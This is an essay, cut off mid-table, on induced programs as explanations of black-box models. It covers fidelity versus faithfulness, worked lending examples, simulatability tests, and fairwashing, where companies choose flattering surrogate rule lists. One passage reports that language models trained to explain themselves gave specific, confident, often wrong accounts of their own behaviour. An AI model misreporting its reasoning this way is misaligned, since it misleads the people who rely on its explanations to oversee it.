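# Induced programs as explanations of AI models, and whether a model is explainable when its learning process is hidden

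## What an induced program is and which parts of its making can be hidden

Courts, hospitals and lenders use machine-learning models to predict who will be arrested again, which patients will die and who will repay a loan. Many of these models are black boxes. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) uses that term for a function that is too complicated for any person to comprehend or that its owner keeps secret. Program induction can give people something readable instead. It searches for a program that reproduces given input-output examples, and the result is a few lines of text such as "if the applicant has missed more than two payments, refuse". The program may describe a black box or replace it, but either way it does not record the search that produced it, or the data and purposes behind that search.

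### A program from five examples

Suppose a lender runs a model that outsiders can query but not open. Someone submits five loan applications and writes down the answers.

| Monthly income (euros) | Missed payments | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | 0 | refuse |
| 2,500 | 0 | approve |
| 3,100 | 1 | approve |
| 2,800 | 4 | refuse |
| 1,500 | 2 | refuse |

The procedure that does the searching is the inducer. It works within a hypothesis language, meaning the operations and syntax from which it may build programs. Let the language here contain comparisons of one input with a number, and if-then rules that return "approve" or "refuse". No single comparison fits all five answers. Income alone fails because the lender refused an applicant on 2,800 euros and approved applicants on 2,500 and 3,100. Missed payments alone fail because two applicants with none got different answers. Two comparisons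 suffice:

```
if missed_payments > 2: refuse
else if income >= 2000: approve
else: refuse
```

The numbers in this program are partly arbitrary. An income cutoff of 1,600 or 2,400 would fit the five answers equally well. So would changing the missed-payments condition to "more than three", but that would reverse the answer for someone with three missed payments and 2,600 euros a month. *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (2026) points out that infinitely many programs fit any finite set of examples but give different outputs for other inputs. An inducer therefore needs a way to choose among the programs that fit, commonly a score that penalises both errors and length.

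The hypothesis language is also a preference, though a less visible one. *From Provable Correctness to Probabilistic Generation* (2025) describes how designers restrict the language to make the search feasible, which also limits what the search can find. *Programs as Black-Box Explanations* (Singh, Ribeiro and Guestrin, 2016) uses a language with logical operators, arithmetic and if-then-else conditions but no loops. Its inducer is simulated annealing, which makes random changes to a candidate program and, as it runs, becomes less likely to keep changes that make the program worse. *Explaining Transition Systems through Program Induction* (Penkov and Ramamoorthy, 2017) combines gradient descent with a path-finding algorithm. *Program Synthesis via Test-Time Transduction* (2025) traces a more recent shift to language models that write candidates in a general-purpose language such as Python.

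*Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages* (2026) uses "program induction" differently, to mean predicting the output for a new input from a handful of examples. A system can do this well without ever producing a program that a person could inspect.

### Describing a model or replacing it

If the lender's model keeps making the decisions, the three lines above are a surrogate program, and the lender's model is the explained model. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), the purpose of a surrogate is to let a user reason with it directly instead of querying the complex model. If the lender replaces its model with the three lines, they become a deployed program, and anyone who reads them is reading the rule actually applied to applicants.

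A surrogate program carries no such assurance. The lender's model might subtract 600 euros from the applicant's income for each missed payment and approve anyone with at least 1,800 left. This formula yields all five answers in the table, but it lets a higher income make up for missed payments, while the surrogate program tests the two separately. An applicant with three missed payments would conclude from the program that no salary could be enough, when 3,600 euros a month would be.

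Rudin gives a higher-stakes example: models that predict re-arrest, most of which use age and criminal history and do not use race explicitly. Because both correlate with race in the available data, a surrogate that predicts arrest from race could match such a model's outputs fairly well while describing a computation the model never performs. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake when it analysed COMPAS, a proprietary risk score widely used in US courts. ProPublica fitted a linear model that included race and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin objects that COMPAS may not depend on race beyond race's correlation with age and criminal record.

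### Fidelity and faithfulness

Fidelity is the share of tested inputs on which a surrogate program and the explained model agree. Craven and Shavlik measured it this way in the 1990s for decision trees that imitated neural networks, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. Ten more applications to the imaginary lender illustrate the calculation.

| Income | Missed payments | Lender's model | Surrogate program | Agree? |
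|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 0 | refuse | refuse | yes |
| 1,400 | 1 | refuse | refuse | yes |
| 1,900 | 0 | approve | refuse | no |
| 2,100 | 0 | approve | approve | yes |
| 2,600 | 3 | refuse | refuse | yes |
| 2,900 | 1 | approve | approve | yes |
| 3,200 | 2 | approve | approve | yes |
| 3,400 | 5 | refuse | refuse | yes |
| 4,200 | 3 | approve | refuse | no |
| 5,000 | 0 | approve | approve | yes |

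They agree on eight of ten, so fidelity is 80%. This figure does not depend on whether the approved applicants repaid their loans. Accuracy can even exceed fidelity. On a set of DNA sequences, Craven and Shavlik's tree classified 87.6% of test examples correctly but agreed with its network on only 85.7%.

The figure also depends on which inputs are tested. Among the two applicants within 100 euros of the program's income cutoff, the program and the model agree on one, so fidelity there is 50%. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (Burger, 2026) reports the same effect in surrogates fitted around fifty individual inputs to a small neural network, all chosen where the network was almost undecided. The average squared difference between the surrogate's and the network's probabilities was 0.1094 close to those inputs and 0.0536 over the whole surrounding region, so the regional average understated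 the disagreement near the inputs being explained.

An explanation is faithful if it reflects how the explained model computes its output, which requires more than matching that output. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. It also states the assumption that lets researchers use fidelity to test faithfulness, which is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. High fidelity can support a claim of faithfulness only as far as this assumption holds, and counterexamples are easy to construct. For example, a table listing the lender's answer for every possible pair of income and missed payments would match the formula on every input but, unlike the formula, would involve no subtraction.

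*Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how often the assumption fails between real models, though its stand-ins were other language models, not programs. The researchers gave eleven language models the same yes-or-no reading questions and compared how strongly each leaned towards yes. They then deleted one sentence at a time from the prompt and compared how far each deletion moved the answer. For the median pair of models, one model's leanings accounted for 72% of the variation in the other's, but its reactions to the deletions accounted for only 45% of the variation in the other's reactions. The gap narrowed once the researchers took the correct answer into account, and it reversed on questions that both models got right, so part of the agreement on answers may simply reflect that the questions have correct answers. The result suggests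 that it is risky to infer matching computation from matching outputs, but it doesn't show how large the risk is for a given surrogate. Researchers also have no settled test for faithfulness. They cannot observe a model's reasoning directly and rely on proxies with differing assumptions, which is why *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls faithfulness an open validation problem.

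### Readable lines and comprehensible programs

A program is readable if a person can follow each line, and comprehensible if a person who has studied it can use it to answer new cases correctly. In *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018) measure comprehensibility as the average accuracy with which people classify new material after they have briefly studied a program and can no longer see it. One of their sample questions uses a relation p, which holds between X and Y if a relation p1 links X to some Z and the same Z to Y. The relation p1 links a parent to a child. John is Mary's father and Mary is Harry's mother, and the question is whether p holds between John and Harry. It does, because p means "grandparent", but readers have to work that out because the word isn't in the program.

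A program can also match a model closely but be too long to understand easily. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra query 32 models that predict how stroke patients will fare and write a surrogate program for each. The surrogates matched the models with a mean R² of 0.976, where 1 is a perfect match. Each surrogate was a sum of simple terms, such as one that takes effect only above a certain age. Any single term is easy to follow, but the median surrogate had 128 of them. A human analyst's version had about a third as many terms, 42, and scored only slightly lower, at 0.959, but 42 terms is still a lot to keep in mind.

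Testing readers is a better way to measure their understanding than asking them whether they understand. In *On the Reliability of Code Comprehension Proxies* (2026), Arvan, De Silva and colleagues had five senior software engineers rank eight pieces of code by difficulty, then gave the same code to 44 students. The time students needed to answer questions about inputs and outputs correlated best with the engineers' ranking. Students' own ratings correlated weakly with it, and results on questions about syntax, such as how many loops the code contains, showed almost no correlation or a negative one. Eight snippets is a small sample, but the syntax result matters for induced programs because their clean syntax is often the main argument for them.

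### What can stay hidden

A reader of a surrogate program may be unable to see the computation inside the explained model, the inducer's search, or the data and aims behind both. The lender's case shows that disclosing one of these reveals little about the others.

If the lender publishes its formula, applicants know exactly how it decides, but not why a missed payment costs 600 euros. That figure might reflect repayment records from a recession year or a manager's dislike of late payers. Applicants also don't know how the analyst arrived at the surrogate. The analyst may have run the inducer forty times and kept the program that looked most reasonable. If instead the analyst publishes the full search log and the lender publishes nothing, applicants can see every candidate program and its score against the lender's answers, but not the formula that produced those answers or the reason for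 it. If the lender releases only its repayment records and commercial goals, many formulas could have come from them, and many surrogates could describe each formula.

In their audit, Liu and Yang also gave GPT-6 Astra the weights of two neural networks, which are the numbers that define each network's computation. Mean R² was 0.951 with the weights and 0.947 with queries alone, so access to the weights barely changed how well the surrogate matched the network. They also kept every query, but a list of queries doesn't show how a language model arrived at its 128 terms.

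When the induced program is itself the deployed model, the search, the data and the aims can all be hidden, though there is no separate explained model to hide. Rudin prints a three-rule program that predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. Rudin reports that it predicts re-arrest as accurately as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. An algorithm called CORELS learned the program from data, but it looks like a rule of thumb that somebody wrote without any, and a reader could not tell from the rules alone which origin was the true one.

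### Three senses of transparency

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) distinguishes three things people may mean by a transparent model. Simulatability means that a person can step through every calculation from the input and parameters to the prediction in reasonable time. Decomposability means that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. Algorithmic transparency concerns the learning algorithm. For a linear model, one can prove that training will converge to a unique solution, even on unseen data, but deep learning offers no such guarantee.

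The three-line loan program is simulatable and decomposable, but not every program is. Lipton argued that an unwieldy rule list or a deep decision tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network, and the 128-term surrogates are plausibly an example. When the program is a surrogate, the labels describe the program and not the model it explains, so a reader may be able to simulate the program but not the model. Lipton classed such explanations separately, as post-hoc interpretation. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, compared them to Newtonian physics, which is reliable for everyday engineering but misleading to anyone who does not know where it breaks down.

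Algorithmic transparency covers only part of the learning process, which consists of the data, objective, search and selection that produced a model or program. A statistician can prove that a linear model has one best solution without knowing whose repayment records were used to fit it. Conversely, an analyst can publish all the data and still use simulated annealing, whose random steps may lead to a different program on the next run.

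A clerk may be able to run a deployed program by hand and say what every line means, even though the search that produced it left no record and the training data sit in a company archive. Such a program is simulatable, because people can follow the whole of it, and decomposable, because they can understand its parts. Writers on explainability disagree about whether hiding the learning process still makes it less explainable, and an applicant may need to know less than an auditor does.

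## A short program fitted to one prediction

A short program is unlikely to reproduce a complex model on every input, but it may do so on inputs close to one that needs explaining, such as a refused loan application. Singh and colleagues built their method on this idea and compared it to decompiling the model's local behaviour. They used programs mainly because many people already read code and because one language can express decision trees, rule lists and linear models, whereas earlier methods that treated the model as a black box had produced only linear ones.

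### Scoring a program around one input

The method needs nothing from the explained model except answers to queries. It makes random changes to the input, queries the model on each changed copy, and gives more weight to copies that stay close to the original. The inducer then looks for a short program that agrees with those answers:

```
p̂ = argmin over p in P of [ L(f, p, Z, Πx) + Ω(p) ]
```

- f is the explained model, which returns 0 or 1.
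- x is the input whose prediction needs explaining.
- Z is the set of randomly changed copies of x.
- Πx gives each copy a weight according to its similarity to x.
- p is a candidate program, and P is the set of candidates that the hypothesis language allows.
- L is the loss, which rises when p and f disagree on copies with large weights.
- Ω is the penalty for complexity.
- p̂ is the program with the lowest total, which becomes the explanation.

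In the prototype, Ω is zero for any program whose expression tree has at most seven nodes and infinite for any larger program. The loss is the negative of a weighted F1 score, which is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN). For a refusal, TP is the total weight of the copies that both the program and the model refuse, FP is the weight of those that only the program refuses, and FN is the weight of those that only the model refuses.

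The imaginary lender can show how this works. Its model subtracts 600 euros per missed payment and requires 1,800, so it refuses an applicant with an income of 2,300 euros and one missed payment. Suppose the inducer is comparing two explanations of that refusal:

```
A: refuse if missed_payments >= 1
B: refuse if missed_payments >= 1 and income < 2400
```

| Income | Missed payments | Weight | Lender's model | Program A | Program B |
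|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,300 | 0 | 0.7 | approve | approve | approve |
| 2,500 | 1 | 0.8 | approve | refuse | approve |
| 2,200 | 1 | 0.9 | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| 2,600 | 2 | 0.5 | refuse | refuse | approve |
| 4,000 | 3 | 0.1 | approve | refuse | approve |

For program A, TP is 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4, FP is 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9 and FN is 0, so its F1 score is 2.8 / 3.7 = 0.757. For program B, TP is 0.9, FP is 0 and FN is 0.5, so its F1 score is 1.8 / 2.3 = 0.783. If every operator, input and number counts as a node, A has three nodes and B has seven, so the penalty is zero for both. The objective is −0.757 for A and −0.783 for B, so B is the better program under this objective.

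The choice between the two programs depends only on the weights. With equal weights, both would score 0.667. If the fourth copy had a weight of 0.7 instead of 0.5, A would score 0.780 and B 0.720, and the applicant would read that any missed payment leads to refusal. Singh and colleagues do not state which similarity function they used.

Neither program is the lender's rule, `income - 600 * missed_payments < 1800`, which also has seven nodes and would reach the best possible objective, −1, if the search found it. Whether a rule fits within the node limit also depends on how it is written. "Refuse if missed payments exceed two or income is below 2,000" has seven nodes, but eleven when written as a chain of if and else.

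The prototype searches by simulated annealing. At each step it grows, shrinks or replaces part of the expression tree. In the standard form of annealing, the search always keeps an improvement, and keeps a change that raises the objective by d with probability exp(−d/T), where T is a temperature that falls over time. Accepting some bad moves early helps the search escape from mediocre programs. Moving from B to A raises the objective by about 0.026, so the search would accept that move 77% of the time at a temperature of 0.1 and less than 1% of the time at 0.005.

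### Six programs and a missing condition

Singh and colleagues tried the prototype on two public datasets, one about hospital readmission and one, called Adult, made up of US census records. The task for Adult is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They trained a decision tree, a random forest (which combines the predictions of many decision trees) and a logistic regression on each dataset, then induced a program for each model's prediction about one person.

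All three models made the correct prediction for the person from the Adult dataset. The decision tree's program was the most compact, and a drawing of the tree confirmed that education made no real difference to this person's prediction. The forest has a much more complex structure and needed a more complicated program.

In the readmission example, only the tree predicted correctly. The program fitted to it described the tree almost correctly but left out the condition that the patient was alive, so it could misdescribe how the tree handles patients who have died. Singh and colleagues do not explain the omission. The random changes may rarely have produced a deceased patient close to the original, or the extra test may not have fitted within seven nodes. They could spot the omission because they could read the tree. A random forest is harder to check this way, but people are more likely to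 want a surrogate program for that kind of model.

These six programs are all the evidence in the paper. Singh and colleagues left a user study to future work and did not measure fidelity on a large scale. They judged the programs compact and readable by looking at them.

Such a program shows which conditions go together with the model's answer near one input. It doesn't show how the search sampled nearby inputs, what the hypothesis language left out, what the size limit was or which random seed the search used. The paper gives the language and the size limit but not the number of samples or the seed, so someone could rerun the search and pick the most convenient program.

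### A program from one game of Pong

Penkov and Ramamoorthy's π-machine explains a series of decisions. It takes a trace, which records a system's state and action at every step, and returns a LISP-style program, in which `(+ a b)` means "a plus b".

The search begins with an empty program and extends it by replacing one number or variable with a small function call. Gradient descent then adjusts the numbers in each candidate to bring its actions closer to the recorded ones. The π-machine uses the same gradients to find which number or variable affects the error most, and expands the program there. A* search, a path-finding algorithm, next develops the candidate with the lowest sum of error and complexity, so every addition counts against a program, which would not happen with a fixed node limit. Complexity is ten times the depth of the expression tree, plus five for each adjustable number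 and one for each variable. A program of depth two with two numbers and two variables has a complexity of 32, to which its error is added.

Penkov and Ramamoorthy first tested the π-machine on systems whose laws they already knew. It recovered the correct laws from one second of simulated motion, taking 18 rounds of search for a pendulum and 146 for an oscillating weight. These results show that the π-machine can find the true program when the language can express it and the data contain no hidden influences.

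They then asked how a neural network that had learned to play the video game Pong positions its paddle when the ball is on the right side of the screen. They recorded a single game and supplied a detector that extracted the positions of the ball and both paddles from each frame. The programs could only add, subtract and scale those positions. Finding the best program took 38 rounds, or about two minutes.

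The second-best program moves the paddle in proportion to its vertical distance from the ball. The best one gives the paddle's position slightly more weight than the ball's, which damps the movement a little. Penkov and Ramamoorthy concluded that the network had learned the dynamics of controlling a paddle as well as the value of each game state. This claim about faithfulness rests on a small difference between two numbers fitted to one game.

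They also let the best program play 100 games. It averaged 11.1 points, against 18.9 for the network and 9.3 for human players. They attribute the gap between the program and the network to on-screen information that the network uses and the detector misses. The gap could also come from the three arithmetic operations or the single game. Points are a poor measure of fidelity, since two players can reach the same score with different moves.

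The program does show that a simple rule about positions accounted for much of how the network moved the paddle during that game. But someone who received only the program would not learn that people chose which positions the rule could use. They also would not learn about the random starting values of the program's numbers, the penalty for complexity or the simpler program that ranked second, all of which the paper describes.

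### Logic rules for a traffic-light network

*Why did you do that?* (Paçacı, Johnson and colleagues, 2019) presents RICE, a method that aims to explain a whole model. RICE systematically varies one input while holding the others fixed, rather than sampling at random. Wherever the output changes, it keeps the examples on either side of the change. A logic learner, CNPInduce, then searches for a program consistent with all these examples.

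The demonstration used a neural network for an imaginary self-driving car. The network receives the colour of a traffic light and its distance, and returns "go" or "stop". Paçacı and colleagues generated 50,000 examples from three rules and added 2% noise to the answers. The rules were to stop at a red light less than 60 metres away, to stop at an amber light between 10 and 80 metres away, and to go on green. The network they saved was 99% accurate.

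A sweep in one-metre steps produced twelve examples. The full set of inputs was too much for CNPInduce, so the researchers kept only the four examples with a red light. In plain terms, the first program it returned was:

```
if red light is on:
    if distance < 60 metres: stop
    else: go
```

For red lights, the program matches both the network's switching point and the rule the network was trained on. In the discarded amber examples, the network stops between 9 and 78 metres, whereas the rule was to stop between 10 and 80. The induced program doesn't cover amber lights, so it doesn't capture this small difference.

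The paper also mistranslates its program, which shows how an explanation can fail after the search has succeeded. The English translation is to go when the light is red and the distance is below 60 metres, and otherwise to stop. This is the reverse of the program and of all four examples, so someone who relied on it would think that the network drives through nearby red lights. A second translation, into logical clauses, repeats the reversal and also tests the red-light input where it should test the distance.

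Paçacı and colleagues acknowledge that the program fits selected examples and that the network may behave differently on other inputs, a weakness they call "indirection". They propose comparing the two on random inputs, which would measure fidelity, but they report no such figure. They also found that the search failed for networks below 90% accuracy. So far, RICE has worked on a network that had almost reproduced a simple rule, which is an easy case for any explanation method.

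The induced program shows where this network switches between stopping and going at a red light. A reader couldn't learn from it that the researchers dropped eight of the twelve examples, that CNPInduce would have offered longer programs on request, or which rules the language couldn't express. The sweep uses no random sample, so there is no sampling seed to disclose, but its one-metre steps limit how precisely it can locate a switch.

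### Testing explanations by prediction

None of these three projects tested whether having the program helps a person predict the model. In 2026 several groups ran this kind of test on language models' explanations of their own answers. The groups disagree about the results and what the test measures.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, make the case for it. They gave a language model a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and collected its answer and explanation. A second language model, the predictor, then guessed how the first would answer a similar question, once without the explanation and once with it. The similar question came from real data and differed in at most two features, so the test stays close to the original input, as Singh and colleagues' sampling does. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the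 explanation delivers:

```
normalized simulatability gain =
    (accuracy with explanation - accuracy without) / (1 - accuracy without)
```

For Gemma 3 4B, explanations raised the predictors' average accuracy from 70.4% to 81.2%. This is a gain of 36.5%, since accuracy rose by 10.8 of a possible 29.6 points. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions, the gains ranged from 11% to 37%. If the explanation were a program and the predictor ran it without mistakes, accuracy with the explanation would equal the program's fidelity on those questions. With a written explanation, accuracy also depends on how the predictor interprets it.

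The average doesn't show that between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight ahead, citing the principle of not taking active measures. With the pedestrians' genders swapped, it chose to swerve.

Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The gain fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, depending on the model family. They take the drop as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But the substitutes still produced gains of 28% to 33%, so most of the benefit came from information that an unrelated model could supply.

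People seem to benefit as well. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, found that explanations improved predictions by both human participants and language models on yes-or-no questions. The improvement depended on how the researchers altered the questions and on who was predicting. The weaker of two language-model predictors gained about 30 percentage points on average and the stronger about 15, because the stronger one already predicted better without explanations.

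The benefit disappeared on less orderly tasks. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for odd behaviour in responses to open-ended prompts and edited the prompts to find its causes. For example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a short function in 26 of 30 attempts when its parameters were named "max" and "min", but in only one of 30 when they were named "a" and "b". The researchers asked two other models to explain their own odd behaviour, and the explanations did not help any of five predictors. After the models were trained to explain themselves, their new explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the explanations were specific, confident and often wrong. The researchers separately trained models to predict their own behaviour and found no sign of privileged self-knowledge.

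Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the difference in tasks may explain why their findings conflict with those of Mayne and colleagues. This is plausible, since a patient record has a few named features that an explanation can cite, while a long conversation contains many possible causes of the model's behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues also use "explanation" to mean only a testable claim about behaviour, not about the model's internal computation or the training data behind it, so even an explanation that passed their test would leave the learning process hidden.

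*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) casts doubt on the test itself by showing that a predictor can do well by solving the task. Given only a task description and the names of the possible answers, predictors scored above 70% on several datasets. Always predicting the correct answer would have scored 50%, because the researchers had balanced the model's right and wrong answers. When they hid the names behind labels such as "Class 1", an "explanation" that only revealed the hidden name beat every real one. Mayne and colleagues subtract the predictor's accuracy without the explanation, which removes credit for what it can do unaided but can't rule out leaks of this kind. Poché and colleagues used fairly small predictors without step-by-step reasoning, and larger ones may make better use of explanations.

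Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, object more broadly to tests that alter a language model's input and compare its answers. A model may change its answer because someone removed a comma or ran it again, so a changed answer may be weak evidence about the explanation. They want researchers to also ask whether explanations help people make decisions, though they accept that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful one.

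Mayne and colleagues partly answer the point about repeated runs. They ran two models many times and calculated that a predictor that always knew each model's most likely answer would achieve a gain of 78% for one model and 91% for the other. The measured gains were 36% and 35%, so randomness accounts for less than half of the shortfall. This calculation doesn't address sensitivity to wording. Despite the dispute, *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) uses the measure to assess the reasoning that models write out before they answer.

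## How two different programs can explain the same model

A search can find several programs that fit a model's answers equally well but refer to different facts about the applicant. Whoever runs the search can then choose which program to show other people.

### Six applicants and two rule lists

Suppose another lender requires a monthly income of at least 1,800 euros from applicants in the north of a city and at least 3,000 euros from applicants in the south. It keeps this rule secret, and an analyst has only its answers to six applications. The analyst finds two rule lists, each a series of if-then rules followed by a default answer, that fit all six answers.

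```
Income list:    if income >= 2000: approve
                else: refuse

Postcode list:  if postcode is northern: approve
                else: refuse
```

| Applicant | Income | Postcode | Lender's model | Income list | Postcode list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,200 | north | approve | approve | approve |
| 2 | 2,600 | north | approve | approve | approve |
| 3 | 3,100 | north | approve | approve | approve |
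| 4 | 1,200 | south | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| 5 | 1,500 | south | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| 6 | 1,700 | south | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| 7 | 2,500 | south | refuse | approve | refuse |

On the first six applicants, both lists have a fidelity of 100%. The income list gets the seventh wrong, so its fidelity drops to six out of seven, or 86%. The postcode list matches all seven decisions but is also wrong about the model, which would approve a southern applicant earning 3,400 euros. If the lender had published the income list after six applications, it could truthfully have claimed perfect fidelity, and readers would have had no reason to suspect that postcode mattered.

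Two different programs that explain the same model are an example of the Rashomon effect, named after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. In *Systemizing Multiplicity*, Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025) trace the term's use in modelling to the statistician Leo Breiman, who pointed out in 2001 that many different models can have similar error rates on the same data. Researchers call such a group of models a Rashomon set. Surrogate programs that match the explained model about equally well also form a Rashomon set.

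### A search for fairer-looking programs

Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, showed that a company can automate the choice of a convenient program. In their scenario, a company's model treats two groups unequally. Some of the people it has judged, the "suing group", complain and ask for an explanation. The company keeps its model secret and gives them a surrogate program that is fairer than the model. They define fairwashing as creating the false impression that a model respects ethical values.

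They measure unfairness by demographic parity, which compares how often two groups get the favourable answer:

```
unfairness = | P(approve | group 1) - P(approve | group 0) |
```

Their algorithm, LaundryML, looks for rule lists with a low value of this objective:

```
objective = (1 - β) * disagreement + β * unfairness + λ * K
```

Disagreement is one minus the list's fidelity on the suing group. K is the number of rules, λ is the penalty for each rule, and β, between 0 and 1, is the weight given to unfairness.

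Suppose 50 northern and 50 southern applicants complain about the lender. Its model approved 30 of the northerners and 15 of the southerners, so its unfairness, the difference in approval rates, is 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.30. An honest two-rule list makes four mistakes, one wrong approval and one wrong refusal in each district, which leaves the approval rates unchanged. A laundered two-rule list copies every approval and also approves eight southerners whom the model refused. With λ = 0.005, the two lists compare as follows.

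| List | Fidelity | Unfairness | Objective at β = 0 | Objective at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 96% | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Laundered | 92% | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.12 |

The laundered list wins whenever β is above 0.2. It more than halves the apparent unfairness for four points of fidelity.

LaundryML finds its first list with CORELS, the algorithm that learned the three-rule arrest program Rudin printed. CORELS searches for the list with the lowest objective and skips branches that cannot contain a better one. LaundryML then bans one of that list's conditions at a time, repeats the search without it and puts the results in a queue. It takes the best list from the queue, records it if it is new, and bans its conditions one at a time in the same way. The company can then choose among the recorded programs by any criterion it likes.

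### Results for a group and for one person

Aïvodji and colleagues tested LaundryML on two datasets. One was Adult, a census dataset of 32,561 people that Singh and colleagues also used, with gender as the sensitive attribute. The other was ProPublica's data on 6,167 offenders in Florida, where the task is to predict reoffending within two years and the sensitive attribute is race. For each dataset, the researchers trained a random forest as the black box on one part of the data and used a separate part as the suing group.

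They enumerated 50 lists for each combination of six β values and two λ values, or 600 lists per dataset. They then chose the list with the highest fidelity among those with at most half the forest's unfairness.

| Dataset | Forest's unfairness | Chosen list's unfairness | Chosen list's fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.13 | 0.058 | 90.8% |
| ProPublica | 0.17 | 0.080 | 74.8% |

The Adult result is more worrying, because a careful auditor might reject the ProPublica list simply for contradicting the forest for one person in four. FairML, a tool that ranks inputs by their influence on a model's predictions, placed gender second for the Adult forest and last for the chosen list. On the ProPublica data, race fell from fifth for the forest to thirteenth for the list.

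A second version of LaundryML explains a single decision. It fits lists to the person's nearest neighbours, here the closest 10% of the suing group, and measures unfairness among them. Fidelity depends only on whether the list gives this person the same answer as the model. Aïvodji and colleagues ran it for 2,634 women in the Adult data and 285 Black people in the ProPublica data. All of them had received the unfavourable answer, and their neighbourhoods showed unfairness above 0.05. With β at 0.9, it found a list with zero unfairness for each woman and a list with at most half the model's unfairness for each person in the ProPublica group.

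These results are less impressive than they sound, because a list that refused everybody in the neighbourhood would match the applicant's refusal and have zero unfairness. But they do show how little protection a single applicant has, since someone who can check an explanation only against their own refusal can't tell such a list from one that accurately describes the model.

### New people and new models

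A program tailored to one set of complainants might fail on others, which would give an auditor a way to catch it. Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues tested this in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021), using four datasets, four kinds of black box and four measures of unfairness. Their surrogates were rule lists, decision trees and logistic regressions. They set a ceiling on unfairness, looked for the surrogate with the best fidelity below it, and repeated this for 300 ceilings to map the trade-off between fidelity and fairness.

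The table gives their results for logistic regressions with at most half the black box's unfairness. The fidelity figures are lower bounds across the black boxes and measures of unfairness.

| Dataset | Black boxes' gap in favourable answers | Fidelity after halving unfairness |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.16 to 0.17 | above 92% |
| Bank marketing | 0.09 to 0.10 | above 96% |
| COMPAS | 0.24 to 0.28 | above 81% |
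| Credit card default | 0.02 to 0.03 | above 90% |

The last row provides little evidence about fairwashing because those models had almost no gap to conceal. COMPAS had the largest gap, and concealing half of it reduced fidelity the most. But the laundered surrogates generally matched the black boxes nearly as well as surrogates fitted without a ceiling.

The surrogates also worked on people outside the suing group, with a similar balance of fidelity and unfairness. Many carried over to other black boxes. One surrogate fitted to a neural network on the Adult data had 95% fidelity to that network and between 93% and 95% fidelity to three other kinds of model. Some combinations failed to transfer within the unfairness ceiling, but a company could often replace its model and keep its old explanation. An auditor who relied on a drop in fidelity to detect these surrogates would miss most of them.

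### The missing objective and the rejected programs

The 90.8% in the Adult experiment is correct, and anyone who ran the list and the forest on the same people would get it again. The list misleads readers because they don't know that the search rewarded low unfairness, or that it produced hundreds of other lists, some of which matched the forest better and showed more of its unfairness. Setting β to zero would remove the reward for low unfairness and make the software an ordinary explanation tool.

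Publishing the objective would help only if outsiders could confirm it. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) examines this problem for counterfactual explanations, which tell people what would have to change for them to get a different answer. An auditor given a description of the procedure can at best check that it could have produced the reported explanation and would have ranked it first, which doesn't prove the company followed the procedure.

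For rule lists, an auditor could recover many of the rejected programs. *Computing the Collection of Good Models for Rule Lists* (2022) gives a method for computing all rule lists up to a chosen length that are nearly as accurate as the best one. If the auditor used the black box's answers as the labels, the method would return every short surrogate that matches the black box nearly as well as the best one does, and the auditor could check whether the company had picked an unusually flattering one. This would be much harder for programs in a language such as Python, because there are far more candidates.

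### Requiring higher fidelity

A strict fidelity threshold limits how much unequal treatment a surrogate can hide. If the two groups are the same size, a surrogate with fidelity f can change the apparent gap between them by at most 2(1 − f). At 92% fidelity the limit is 0.16, which equals the reduction in the lender example, and at 99% it is 0.02. But many short programs that weren't built to hide anything would also fail a 99% test.

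A threshold does much less to stop a company from substituting one input for another. *How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2019) proves that even an explanation with perfect fidelity can mislead. In the proof, two inputs always have the same value. The model uses the one people consider unacceptable, and the explanation uses the other. The lender's first six applicants are a small example, because every northerner earned more than 2,000 euros and every southerner earned less.

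Lakkaraju and Bastani also tested whether such explanations affect people's trust in a model. They asked 47 law students which facts a model for bail decisions should and shouldn't use. The students considered race and gender the most objectionable, and earlier jail terms and missed court dates the most relevant. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender and left out the two relevant facts. The model was a readable set of rules, but they treated it as a black box and fitted three explanations to it. Each of 41 students then saw either the model or one explanation and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

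| What students saw | Fidelity | Share who trusted the model |
|---|---|---|
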